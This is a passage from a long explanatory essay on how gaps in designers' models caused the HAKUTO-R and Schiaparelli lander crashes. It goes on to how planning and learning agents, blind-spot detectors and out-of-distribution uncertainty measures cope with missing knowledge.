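At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than one metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but ispace (2023) later determined that the lander was about five kilometres up. It continued down at the same speed until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. A fall of five kilometres in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at about 127 metres per second, which fits the company's estimate of more than 100.

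ispace's statement does not explain how a rise of three kilometres led to an error of five. Part of the difference may be drift, because an altitude calculated from motion alone becomes less accurate once no other measurement corrects it.

In its simplest form, a filter like this accepts a reading $z$ only if it lies within some threshold $T$ of the current estimate $\hat z$:

$$|z-\hat z| < T$$

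A larger difference can mean that the sensor has failed or that the estimate is wrong. This filter accounted only for sensor failure, so it treated a difference caused by a gap in the designers' knowledge of the route as a random hardware fault.

Whether that assumption is sensible depends on the terrain. Suppose a laser develops such a fault on one descent in a thousand. Over a plain where the ground drops three kilometres on one descent in a million, a sudden jump in the reading is a thousand times more likely to come from a fault than from the ground. On the route into Atlas Crater the ground drops on every descent, so the odds are a thousand to one in favour of the ground. The reading is identical in both cases, so the software can identify the likelier explanation only if it has information about the terrain.

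A random glitch also tends to go away, but the crater floor stayed three kilometres lower. Once the filter had rejected the laser's readings, nothing corrected the altitude estimate, so later readings would have looked just as wrong. Uber's one-second braking delay had a similar weakness.

### The change of landing site

ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain of basalt with few craters. It moved the landing to Atlas after its critical design review in February 2021, the review at which engineers settle a detailed design before building it. SpaceNews quotes Ujiie as saying that the company wanted "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and its payload customers. The US engineering organisation Draper had developed the landing software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace because the fault came from the company's own requirements.

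A filter that assumes smooth ground is reasonable for a landing on a plain. The new site made that assumption false without any change to the software, so a code review could still have found that the software met all its requirements.

The move also reduced the value of the verification already done. According to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*, ispace had used real terrain data to test the descent to Lacus Somniorum extensively. But those tests provided evidence only about that plain. According to Ujiie, in an Associated Press story reproduced in Copernical's *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch* (2023), the simulations did not include the new site's terrain. In its own, more guarded statement, ispace concedes that earlier simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route".

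The route matters because a lander landing on a level crater floor still has to cross the rim. Engineers who checked only the slope and roughness of the landing site could have approved Atlas without noticing the problem.

Accounts differ on when ispace changed the site. Mehta puts the decision a month before the December 2022 launch, while Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* says several months. A month would have left little time to repeat a large test campaign, but an engineer could have found this problem with a much smaller check, by plotting the height of the ground along the new route and comparing the biggest drop with the filter's threshold.

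The crater rim was therefore a neglected situation that the available terrain data could have revealed. In this respect it resembles the jaywalkers in Tempe.

### Why more simulated landings did not help

Schiaparelli's engineers relied on Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same descent many times with slightly different values for uncertain quantities such as wind, air density and the lander's speed. The spread of the results shows how much these uncertainties matter, and engineers use it to set safety margins. Tolker-Nielsen says the method is state of the art and also used by NASA, but that the results become meaningless if one of the underlying models is not representative enough.

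An invented example shows how this can happen even when the statistics are correct. Suppose the highest rotation rate in each simulated descent follows a bell curve with an average of 90 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 20. The IMU's limit of 187.5 is nearly five standard deviations above the average. Only about one run in two million would exceed it, so 10,000 runs would almost certainly produce no saturation. The engineers could then use a standard statistical rule to state, with 95% confidence, that the probability of saturation is below 3 in 10,000.

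Now suppose that the fluctuating canopy, which the simulator leaves out, adds 60 degrees per second to every real descent. The average rises to 150, and about 3% of real descents exceed the limit, a hundred times the engineers' upper bound. Their bound is correct only for simulated descents, so running the simulator more often would lower it without changing the 3%.

A second simulator may have the same gap as the first. Schiaparelli's team also had an avionics test bench, which ran the flight software on flight-like electronics. Its parachute model, like the main simulator's, left out sideways movement and fluctuations in area as the canopy inflated. The bench had a real IMU, but engineers used it only to check electrical connections and the signs of its signals. They could not make it sense simulated motion, so the bench could not show how the guidance software would respond to a saturated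 IMU.

A simulation would show Schiaparelli's crash only if it corrected both mistaken beliefs, by including violent motion under the parachute and a long saturation flag. With mild motion, the simulated IMU would rarely or never saturate, so the length of the flag would make no difference. If the motion were violent but the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably still land. Engineers who tested each correction separately could therefore have concluded that neither mattered.

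The rest of the simulation was good enough to show the failure. A month after the crash, ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reported that simulations of the control system clearly reproduced the lander's behaviour once engineers fed in the erroneous IMU data, which they did not have until the flight.

HAKUTO-R's simulations had the same weakness in a simpler form. However much engineers vary a lander's speed, position and sensor noise over a simulated plain, the ground never drops three kilometres. The flight software's design assumed that no such drop would happen, and the simulated terrain didn't include one, so the simulations could not expose the error. Similarly, an agent trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's errors, and a mathematical proof that uses a wrong physical value may not hold for the real system.

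Simulation can still reveal missing knowledge. JPL's simulation of Schiaparelli's parachute did show saturation, because a different team had built it from different data. The inquiry board therefore recommended that JPL use its own tools to review the parachute model for the 2020 mission. The value of such a review depends on how differently the reviewers learned about parachutes. If both teams had taken their model from the same textbook, they would probably have made the same mistake.

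### Sanity checks and wider margins

One could reply that neither team needed better knowledge of the world, because a few simple checks and wider margins might have saved both landers regardless of what their designers believed about parachutes or craters.

This is largely right for Schiaparelli. The board believed that the lander could still have landed after the software mishandled the saturation. It recommended, among other checks, that the software reject a negative altitude, and an altitude that changed from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second. The lander was also receiving radar echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had really been upside down. These checks require no understanding of supersonic parachutes.

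But a check helps only if the software can act on the result. Schiaparelli's software detected that its measurements disagreed. Its designers had considered only a radar failure, so the software had no procedure for handling an error in its estimate of the lander's orientation. The board suggested recalculating the lander's tilt from the radar's several beams and adding backup modes for landing in a degraded state. ESA would have had to design and test those modes on a project that was short of money and had already given up its redundant electronics.

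HAKUTO-R is a harder case for this reply because its filter was itself a sanity check. A rule against sudden jumps in altitude would have helped Schiaparelli, but a very similar rule made HAKUTO-R discard the correct reading. Checks are safer when they reject only what is physically impossible. A lander cannot be underground, but its height above the ground can suddenly change by three kilometres if it flies over a cliff.

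The safer kind of check was possible on HAKUTO-R too. After the scheduled landing time, the lander had an estimated altitude of zero but was still descending and had not touched anything. The software could have treated this as a sign that the estimate was wrong and gone back to using the laser. This might not have saved the lander. Descending five kilometres at one metre per second takes 83 minutes, so the lander would have had to drop quickly and brake again, and ispace does not say how much fuel it had left. A check at the crater rim would have been more useful. For example, the software could have resumed using the laser's readings if they stayed consistent with one another after the jump.

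Wider margins have a similar limitation. Engineers normally base a margin on the spread of their model's results, so if the model leaves out a large effect, the margin will be too small. Schiaparelli's 25% margin looked adequate only because the simulated parachute motion was so mild. On HAKUTO-R, a threshold of more than three kilometres would have accepted the correct reading, but it would also have accepted a faulty reading that was wrong by nearly three kilometres.

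The board's better suggestion was to choose some margins without relying on the detailed model. It recommended testing the guidance software against a simple force that pulls on the lander and changes in strength and direction. Engineers can make this force very violent without knowing what would cause it, but they still have to guess how violent it should be and know that the parachute's pull is what they need to vary. To use the same approach on HAKUTO-R, engineers would first have had to think of simulating sudden drops in the ground.

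### ispace's second crash

ispace tried again on 6 June 2025, Japan time, with a lander called Resilience, and crashed again. This time the laser rangefinder did not provide altitude data until the lander was less than half a mile above the ground, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reported. By then the lander could not slow down enough. ispace (2025) attributed the crash to "an anomaly in the LRF hardware" (LRF stands for laser rangefinder) and ruled out the landing software. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) adds that, according to the company, its software corrections after the first crash had worked.

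The rangefinder may have failed at random, or its failure may reflect another gap in knowledge. ispace found no sign that it had installed the instrument wrongly or that the lander was badly tilted. It concluded that the rangefinder's performance had either deteriorated during the flight or been "lower than expected" from the start. If the instrument performed as it always would have in those conditions, the engineers were mistaken about what it could do, and a second unit of the same model would probably have failed in the same way.

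The possible causes include both hardware faults and misjudgements by engineers. Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* lists unexpected reflectivity of the lunar surface, an unfavourable laser angle or low laser power, poor performance at high speed, and damage from radiation. Radiation damage would be a hardware fault, and so would a laser that had lost power in flight. But engineers could have misjudged the surface's reflectivity, the beam's angle or the effect of speed even if the instrument was working perfectly. The newsletter Moon Monday reported that Resilience carried a different rangefinder from the first lander because the manufacturer had discontinued the earlier model. ispace therefore could not rely on its experience with the old one, which had worked correctly over Atlas.

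An external task force examined the crash as a failure of the wider system as well as of the rangefinder. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include a better process for choosing suppliers, more resources for testing, and better design and validation of fault detection. These would make most sense if ispace had known too little about the instrument, but they would also be good advice after an ordinary hardware fault. The task force included Ujiie and other ispace staff, so it was not fully independent. The available evidence is not enough to establish the cause, though a gap in knowledge seems at least as likely as a broken part.

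The task force also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares camera images of the ground with a stored map to work out where it is. ispace says it will install this on future landers, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) is due to launch the next lander in 2028. The system would give the software information that does not depend on a laser, and it might have helped over Atlas if engineers had loaded the map for the new route.

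## Agents that plan or learn from an incomplete model

Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R followed procedures that engineers had written in advance. Many other autonomous systems work out their own actions. Some plan by searching a model of the world for the best sequence of actions, and others learn by trial and error, often in a simulator. Either way, the system can respond only to what its description of the world includes. In a real crash, this limitation combines with many other causes, but researchers have also studied it in small artificial tasks, where they can leave one item out of the description and measure the effect.

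### Markov decision processes

These studies describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of making one decision after another. An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions $A$
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$

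A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, can make later rewards count for less. Planning and learning are two ways to look for the policy with the highest value. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters.

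Designers usually describe a state by a list of features, such as the agent's position and speed. If they leave out a feature, two different situations can look like the same state to the agent. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. For a car trained there, an ambulance and a big white car are the same state. A policy has only one action per state, so the car drives on in both cases, and further practice in the simulator will not change that.

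Practice on real streets might not change it either. Suppose the penalty is 1 for pulling over for an ordinary white car and 100 for failing to pull over for an ambulance, and one in a thousand of these vehicles is an ambulance. The average penalty is then 0.1 for driving on and 0.999 for pulling over, so driving on is the better policy for the merged state, even though it blocks every ambulance. More data would give a more precise estimate of how common ambulances are, but the best policy would stay the same unless they made up more than one in 101 of the vehicles.

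### A rug outside the model

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies undesired effects of an agent's actions that are missing from the model it plans with. Its main example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The designers modelled everything that affects the robot's speed but overlooked a rug, which gets dirty when the robot pushes the box over it.

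Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses the rug, while the route around it takes 9. Each step has a reward of −1, so without discounting the two routes are worth −6 and −9. The planner chooses the direct route, and a proof that this plan is optimal for the model would be correct. The engineers then check that the box reaches the goal within 8 steps. The robot passes every time, even though it ruins the rug, while a robot that went around the rug would fail.

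Running the check in a simulator built from the same model would not help, because the simulated floor has no rug either. On a real floor, somebody might notice the dirt, but the check records only the number of steps.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes similar cases from products in use. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The cars had a sensible rule against hitting obstacles, but their dynamic knowledge was incorrect because it did not include the fact that a car can startle birds by edging forward. The developers later added this. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

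Designers miss such effects partly because they are hard to think of and partly because people use products in different places from where the makers tested them. People also disagree about what counts as damage. Some users would accept a dirty rug if keeping it clean made the robot take ten times as long.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

One remedy is to let the robot learn about the damage after deployment. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the original model and add a second reward function that penalizes side effects. The robot collects feedback on its actions and trains a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions nobody has judged yet. It then plans again, with the original task still taking priority, but the user can allow some "slack", the largest loss of performance they will accept to avoid side effects.

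Their algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids a side effect altogether. It solves the planning problem twice, the second time with every harmful action disabled, and subtracts the first result from the second. In the rug example, the slack is 9 − 6 = 3 steps. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution and the side effect is unavoidable.

The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, a robot pushed a box over surfaces with a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. In the other, a car could drive through puddles slowly, at a cost of 2 per move, or quickly, at a cost of 1 plus a penalty for the splash. The penalty was 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not.

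The type of feedback made a large difference. Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and specifies a better action, needed the fewest samples but required constant supervision. Judgements of randomly chosen actions reduced the damage substantially after 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable, and adding more did not always help, because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited. The robot could also learn without human help by exploring a simulator, but only if its designers had already programmed in the penalties. They could not do this for damage they had not thought of.

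Performance on the task fell only slightly. The slack that the algorithm computed was typically within 15% of the task's cost. The detour around the rug adds 50%, so if the user allowed only 15% in that example, the agent would still dirty the rug.

These results also depend on a favourable assumption. In the main experiments, the box-pushing robot's state already included the type of surface under it, so the robot lacked only the knowledge that some surfaces matter. When the researchers removed the surface type, so that the penalty model could use only whether the robot was pushing the box, learning worked much less well.

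In the rug example, suppose two of the six steps on the direct route cross the rug, with a penalty of 10 each. A penalty model with no feature for the surface can only learn the average penalty per push, which is 20/6, or about 3.3. It then predicts a total of 20 for the direct route and 30 for the longer one, whose real penalty is zero. The robot would still cross the rug, even with enough slack for the detour. Feedback can correct a missing penalty, but it can't do so here because the model has no variable for the surface.

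Sometimes the missing variable is a count of past events. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a car passenger who tolerates occasional splashes but not frequent ones. The car's state has no record of past splashes because navigation does not require one. Their method learns a small machine that changes its internal node during the trip and predicts at the end how bad the trip was. The method does not enlarge the original model, and it outperformed the earlier approach on two test tasks. But the machine's input is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car is driving fast or passing through a puddle near pedestrians, and the researchers assume that somebody supplies this list. The method can learn how often puddles matter only if a person has included puddles in the list.

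### Changing the environment instead

If a robot cannot represent a rug, its owner can cover the rug with a protective sheet. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes a systematic way to make such changes. The robot shows the user some sample routes. The user estimates the damage and chooses the change that most reduces the penalty for damage, after subtracting the cost of the change. The robot then plans again in the altered room, and the user undoes the change if it prevents the robot from doing its job or fails to reduce the damage.

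In the 2022 box-pushing experiments, crossing the rug or knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5, and the user could choose among 24 changes to the environment. Covering a rug with a sheet had a penalty of 0.2 per square, and removing it had a penalty of 0.4 per square. Covering a six-square rug therefore had a net benefit of 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, compared with 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 for removing it. After seeing at most five routes, the user could find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. The robot needed no new knowledge, because the sheet protects the rug whether or not the robot's model includes rugs.

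Learning from feedback also failed in this experiment, but the comparison was unfair to it because the researchers set the slack to zero, so the robot could not take any detour that made the task slower. A second test, with a simulated car and potholes, was fairer in this respect, with a slack of 25%. Feedback failed again, this time because the car's state consisted only of its location. A user who considered every possible change, such as filling potholes or lowering speed limits, could prevent all the damage after seeing ten routes, while one who considered only four changes could reduce it but not eliminate it.

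Saisubramanian and colleagues note that companies already modify environments to suit their robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to protect its robots from glare. But users must be able to predict the robot's behaviour from a few routes, and a permanent change may cause problems for other robots or later tasks.

Both remedies also start only after somebody knows about the damage. The researchers therefore limit them to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. An owner can tolerate one dirty rug while the robot learns, but the same procedure would be unacceptable for a car that fails to predict a jaywalker's path.

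### The qualification problem

The designers could have thought of this particular rug, but they could not have completed the list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called a closely related difficulty the qualification problem. Nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends, because someone can always think of another. For example, rowing across a river requires a boat and oars, but the oars must also fit the rowlocks, the boat must not leak, and nobody can have chained it to the bank.

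Strictly speaking, the rug example illustrates the related ramification problem, which is that nobody can list all of an action's effects. The push succeeds but also dirties the rug. The ambulance is a better example of the qualification problem, because driving on is right only if the white vehicle is not an ambulance. Engineers can convert one problem into the other by redefining success. If success requires both a box at the goal and a clean rug, the push can succeed only if there is no rug on the route.

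McCarthy responded by developing forms of logic in which a machine concludes that its plan will work by assuming that nothing unusual will prevent it, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns otherwise. People seem to do something similar when they get into a boat without inspecting the rowlocks. These forms of logic let a machine act without a complete list of possible obstacles, but the machine must still be able to represent the contrary evidence. For example, a planner with no variable for floor coverings cannot withdraw its plan when a rug appears.

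Developers can improve a model even though the qualification problem prevents them from completing it. The developers in Boston, for example, added the missing fact about seagulls. A model can be good enough for its purpose if the conditions it omits are rare or harmless. But tests derived from the model cannot show whether the omitted conditions are rare or harmless, for the same reason that tests based on requirements do not detect a missing requirement.

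### Learning where the blind spots are

An agent that cannot distinguish an ambulance from a white car might still learn to ask for help when it meets either. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, trains in a simulator. An observer who can perceive the whole situation then judges the agent's actions in the real environment.

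Let $A(s,a)$ be 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in the real state $s$ and 1 if it is not. The agent does not receive $s$ itself, only an incomplete observation $o$ of it, and takes the action $\pi(o)$. The observation is a blind spot if the action is wrong in at least one of the real states behind it:

$$\exists s \text{ behind } o \text{ such that } A(s,\pi(o)) = 1$$

The researchers do not try to correct the agent's action, because any single action for the merged state of ambulances and white cars would be wrong for one of them. Novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, would not help either, because the agent's features do not distinguish an ambulance from a white car.

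The observer's judgements are hard to interpret. Suppose the agent drives on past nine white cars and one ambulance, which all look the same to it. The observer labels this action "acceptable" nine times and "unacceptable" once. A majority vote would classify the situation as safe, but by the definition above, the single "unacceptable" label is enough to show that it is a blind spot.

Acceptable labels are much weaker evidence than unacceptable ones. If 10% of all observations are blind spots, and the agent's action in a blind spot is acceptable nine times out of ten, then an observation with ten acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones still has a 3.7% chance of being a blind spot. After thirty acceptable labels, the chance is about 0.5%.

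Nobody knows these two rates in advance, so the researchers estimate them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for combining conflicting judgements. It first averages the labels for each observation to make a rough guess at which observations are blind spots. From these guesses it estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe observations receive each label. It then uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

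Demonstrations add another source of error. If the observer performs the task while the agent watches, the agent can compare the observer's actions with those it would have taken. But two different actions may both be fine, so a mismatch no longer proves a blind spot.

The last step trains a random forest on the estimated labels to predict blind spots in observations the agent has not yet encountered. The agent then asks for help whenever the predicted probability of a blind spot exceeds a threshold. This can work only if blind spots correlate with features the agent has. A car with no feature for emergency vehicles may still have features for size and colour, and could learn to ask for help when it observes a large white vehicle.

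### Results in two games

The researchers tested the method on two simple computer games, each with a training version and an altered version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The altered version adds bad fruit, and the agent receives a penalty of 100 for being directly under it. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high before swooping through the gap. The altered version adds copper pipes, where flying high incurs the same penalty. The agent's features do not include the type of fruit or the material of the pipes.

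The observer was also a program, with access to the missing feature. A strict observer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes. With a lenient observer, the results for Flappy Bird were:

| How the agent decides when to ask for help | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Trained on corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
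| Trained on demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Trained on demonstrations, with mismatches reviewed | −373.46 | 5% |

The agent asked for help on only about one decision in seven, but the corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. The agent still made many serious mistakes.

The result in the bottom row is surprising because the agent had more accurate labels than the one trained on plain demonstrations. After each demonstration, the observer reviewed every mismatch and said whether the agent's own choice would have been acceptable. Early in the flight, that choice was usually acceptable, so the agent learned not to ask there. It then flew high and got into dangerous situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, because the expert avoided them by always flying low at copper pipes.

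Corrections have a milder form of this problem, because the observer steps in before the agent reaches the worst situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reduced it by having the agent estimate where an unacceptable action would have led and mark those situations as dangerous too. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent make its mistakes without interruption.

The quality of the predictions varied widely. The researchers measured it by the F1 score, which combines the share of blind spots found with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. With a lenient observer in Catcher, the score on new observations was at least 0.70 when the training situations were chosen at random, 0.52 with corrections and 0.27 with demonstrations. Random sampling is the least realistic method, because it would mean putting a real car into arbitrary situations,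 including dangerous ones.

A better predictor did not always produce a safer agent. When the demonstrator in Catcher chose acceptable actions instead of perfect ones, the greater variety raised the chance of ranking a random blind spot above a random safe observation from 60% to 96%. Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7 because the algorithm underestimated the number of blind spots. This set the threshold for asking for help too high, so the agent asked on 15% of decisions instead of 29%.

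### What a deployed system may lack

The method needs an attentive observer who can perceive what the agent cannot. In the experiments, the observer was a program that monitored the agent continuously. The operator in Tempe could have supplied the missing information from her view of the road, but she was looking at her phone. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not test the method with people, and they point out that human corrections arrive late, so an agent may attribute a correction to the wrong action.

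The situation also has to occur while somebody is watching, which is unlikely if it is as rare as the mattress on the delivery robot's route. This was easy in the games, because bad fruit and copper pipes appeared regularly in the altered versions. A game also has few enough states for the same observation to recur and be labeled many times. A car's camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so engineers would first have to decide which images count as the same situation.

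The agent's features may also leave out information it needs. If a car records only the distance and speed of other vehicles, it may be unable to tell ambulances from the rest, and it would then have to ask about every vehicle or about none.

A later paper by the same group, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), drops the assumption that the helper is always right. Its example is a person who recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable driving among large trucks, and a car with the opposite strengths. The car's sensors detect the features that distinguish ambulances, but the car learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. The method looks for ignored features that help to predict what the person does. If the person and the car disagree and such a feature is present, the method treats the case as a probable blind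 spot of the car. If no such feature is present, it treats the disagreement as the person's mistake. The system can then hand control to whichever is less likely to make a mistake.

This arrangement is more realistic, and it deals with a milder gap, since the missing information is already in the sensor data. It also relies on the person and the simulator having different weaknesses. If flooded underpasses are new to both, the comparison will not reveal that both would drive into one.

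### Learned world models and unfamiliar ground

Engineers no longer have to choose all the features by hand. They can instead train a "world model", which predicts how a scene will change and what an action will do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes world models as increasingly popular and cites an architecture by Yann LeCun that predicts abstract features relevant to the agent's goals instead of every pixel. A large and varied collection of training video would probably include both rugs and ambulances, so a model trained on it should have fewer gaps than a small hand-written one.

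But a model that keeps only the relevant features can merge states just as a designer can. If nothing in its training depended on the difference between a white van and an ambulance, it may discard that difference, and the omission is harder to find because no engineer wrote down the list of features. Sifakis raises a separate limitation, which is that a world model can predict what might happen but cannot by itself determine what the agent should do. A robot could predict the dirt on the rug perfectly and still choose the direct route if its reward counts only steps.

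Another approach is to let a robot continue learning in the place where it works. In *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) tested this with a four-legged robot in a forest for which it had no map. A learning program controls the robot while it stays at least 1.2 metres from obstacles and keeps its body within 15 centimetres of its normal height. Outside those limits, a conventional controller that does not learn takes over until the robot is back within them. The learning program also trains on the conventional controller's actions, and prioritises past experiences that resemble the current situation.

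On a path of packed dirt and rounded stones, the robot completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips without falling or hitting anything. Two other methods, one published by members of the same group in 2025, each completed 10 of 20. The difference is large, but the sample is small, with twenty trips by one robot on one path, and the trips were not independent because the robot was learning throughout.

This kind of learning can supply missing training examples and correct errors in the robot's model of how the ground responds to its feet, but it does not change what the designers chose to measure. The robot's reward covers its stability, its distance from obstacles, its progress, its speed and how often the conventional controller has to intervene. The reward includes nothing about damage to the forest, so the robot has no reason to avoid a bed of seedlings, just as the other robot had no reason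 to avoid the rug.

The limits that trigger the conventional controller are also conditions that somebody wrote in advance. The robot's one failure was in a "dead zone", the researchers' term for ground that the robot can reach but that exceeds its capabilities. Neither limit directly tests for such ground. A robot could walk into a dead zone at its normal height, with no obstacle within 1.2 metres, and the conventional controller would not take over until the robot was already in difficulty.

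## Robots that estimate their own uncertainty

The agents in Catcher and Flappy Bird learned when to ask for help from an observer who could perceive what they could not. Most robots have no such observer, so researchers look for signs of missing knowledge in the learned system itself. They usually measure how confident a network is, how much several networks disagree, or how far an input lies from the training data. Each of these methods can work, but each gives no warning under some conditions.

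### Why a network can be confident about something new

A simple classifier adds up the evidence for a label into a score $z$ and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's network distinguishes parked objects from pedestrians, and its score for "parked object" rises with the amount of flat, upright surface in the picture. A cardboard box gets a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The mattress that two people are carrying shows ten times as much of this surface, so it gets a score of 20, which gives a probability about two parts in a billion short of 100%. The network's confidence is much higher for the mattress, even though the training data contained many boxes and almost no mattresses.

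The formula uses only how far the input lies from a boundary and on which side, regardless of how many training examples resembled it. It divides all the probability between its two labels. Larger networks built from the common ReLU unit (which replaces negative numbers with zero) also become linear far enough out in any direction, so their scores usually keep growing with distance.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often image classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images. "Out-of-distribution" inputs come from a different source than the training data. The researchers took 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

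Low confidence can also be misleading, because it can mean that the known labels are hard to choose between rather than that the input is new. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is low, even though the pictures come from the same collection as its training data.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can train several networks on the same task from different random starts and compare their answers. Where the training data leave the answer open, the networks may settle on different ones. The usual measure splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

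$$H(\bar p) = \overline{H(p_k)} + I$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and $I$ is their disagreement. If one network predicts a pedestrian with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks predict 0.5, the total is again 1 bit but the disagreement is zero. The two terms separate chance from missing knowledge, as in the law of total variance, but with entropy in place of variance.

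The method fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer. They are normally trained on the same photographs, so if the flat surfaces in those photographs always belong to parked objects, every network may learn that flat surfaces indicate parked objects and misclassify the mattress.

More data of the familiar kind can make this worse. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated the uncertainty in its last layer. As the training set grew, the estimated uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was hardly better than a network with no such estimate. Young's hidden bit illustrates that the true uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs need not fall. The estimate shrinks anyway because it includes only uncertainty about the network's parameters, which familiar data are enough to determine.

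### Distance from the training data

A third approach ignores the network's answer and measures how unusual the input is. Engineers take the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its output, and compare them with the average features of each training class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

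Here $f(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average.

With many features, ordinary variation can hide a real difference. Suppose there are 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. For familiar inputs, $d^2$ averages 512 and typically varies by about 32. A shift of four standard deviations in one feature adds only about 16, well within the normal variation. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features chosen for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

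Sometimes a network's features don't capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The distance method ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

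If a network computes the same features for a dog $x$ and a cat $x'$, so that $f(x) = f(x')$, then every score computed from $f$ is also the same for both, whether it measures confidence, distance or disagreement between output layers that share those features. A better formula for the score therefore cannot separate them. The network has merged two states, as the car did with ambulances and white cars. An ensemble whose members learn their own features might tell the two animals apart, but training does not require any member to learn the difference either.

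Larger networks trained on more varied pictures retain more of these differences. But Li and colleagues found that one of the largest they tested, trained on images from across the internet, had an error of over 5% on a hard set of unfamiliar images. They measured this error after training a detector directly on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Two signals for a robot arm

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a warning system for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The robot's policy uses camera images to generate a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few and then generates a new sequence. The policy is generative, so it draws from a range of possible movements and may produce different ones for the same image. FIPER needs no examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect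 and too varied to cover.

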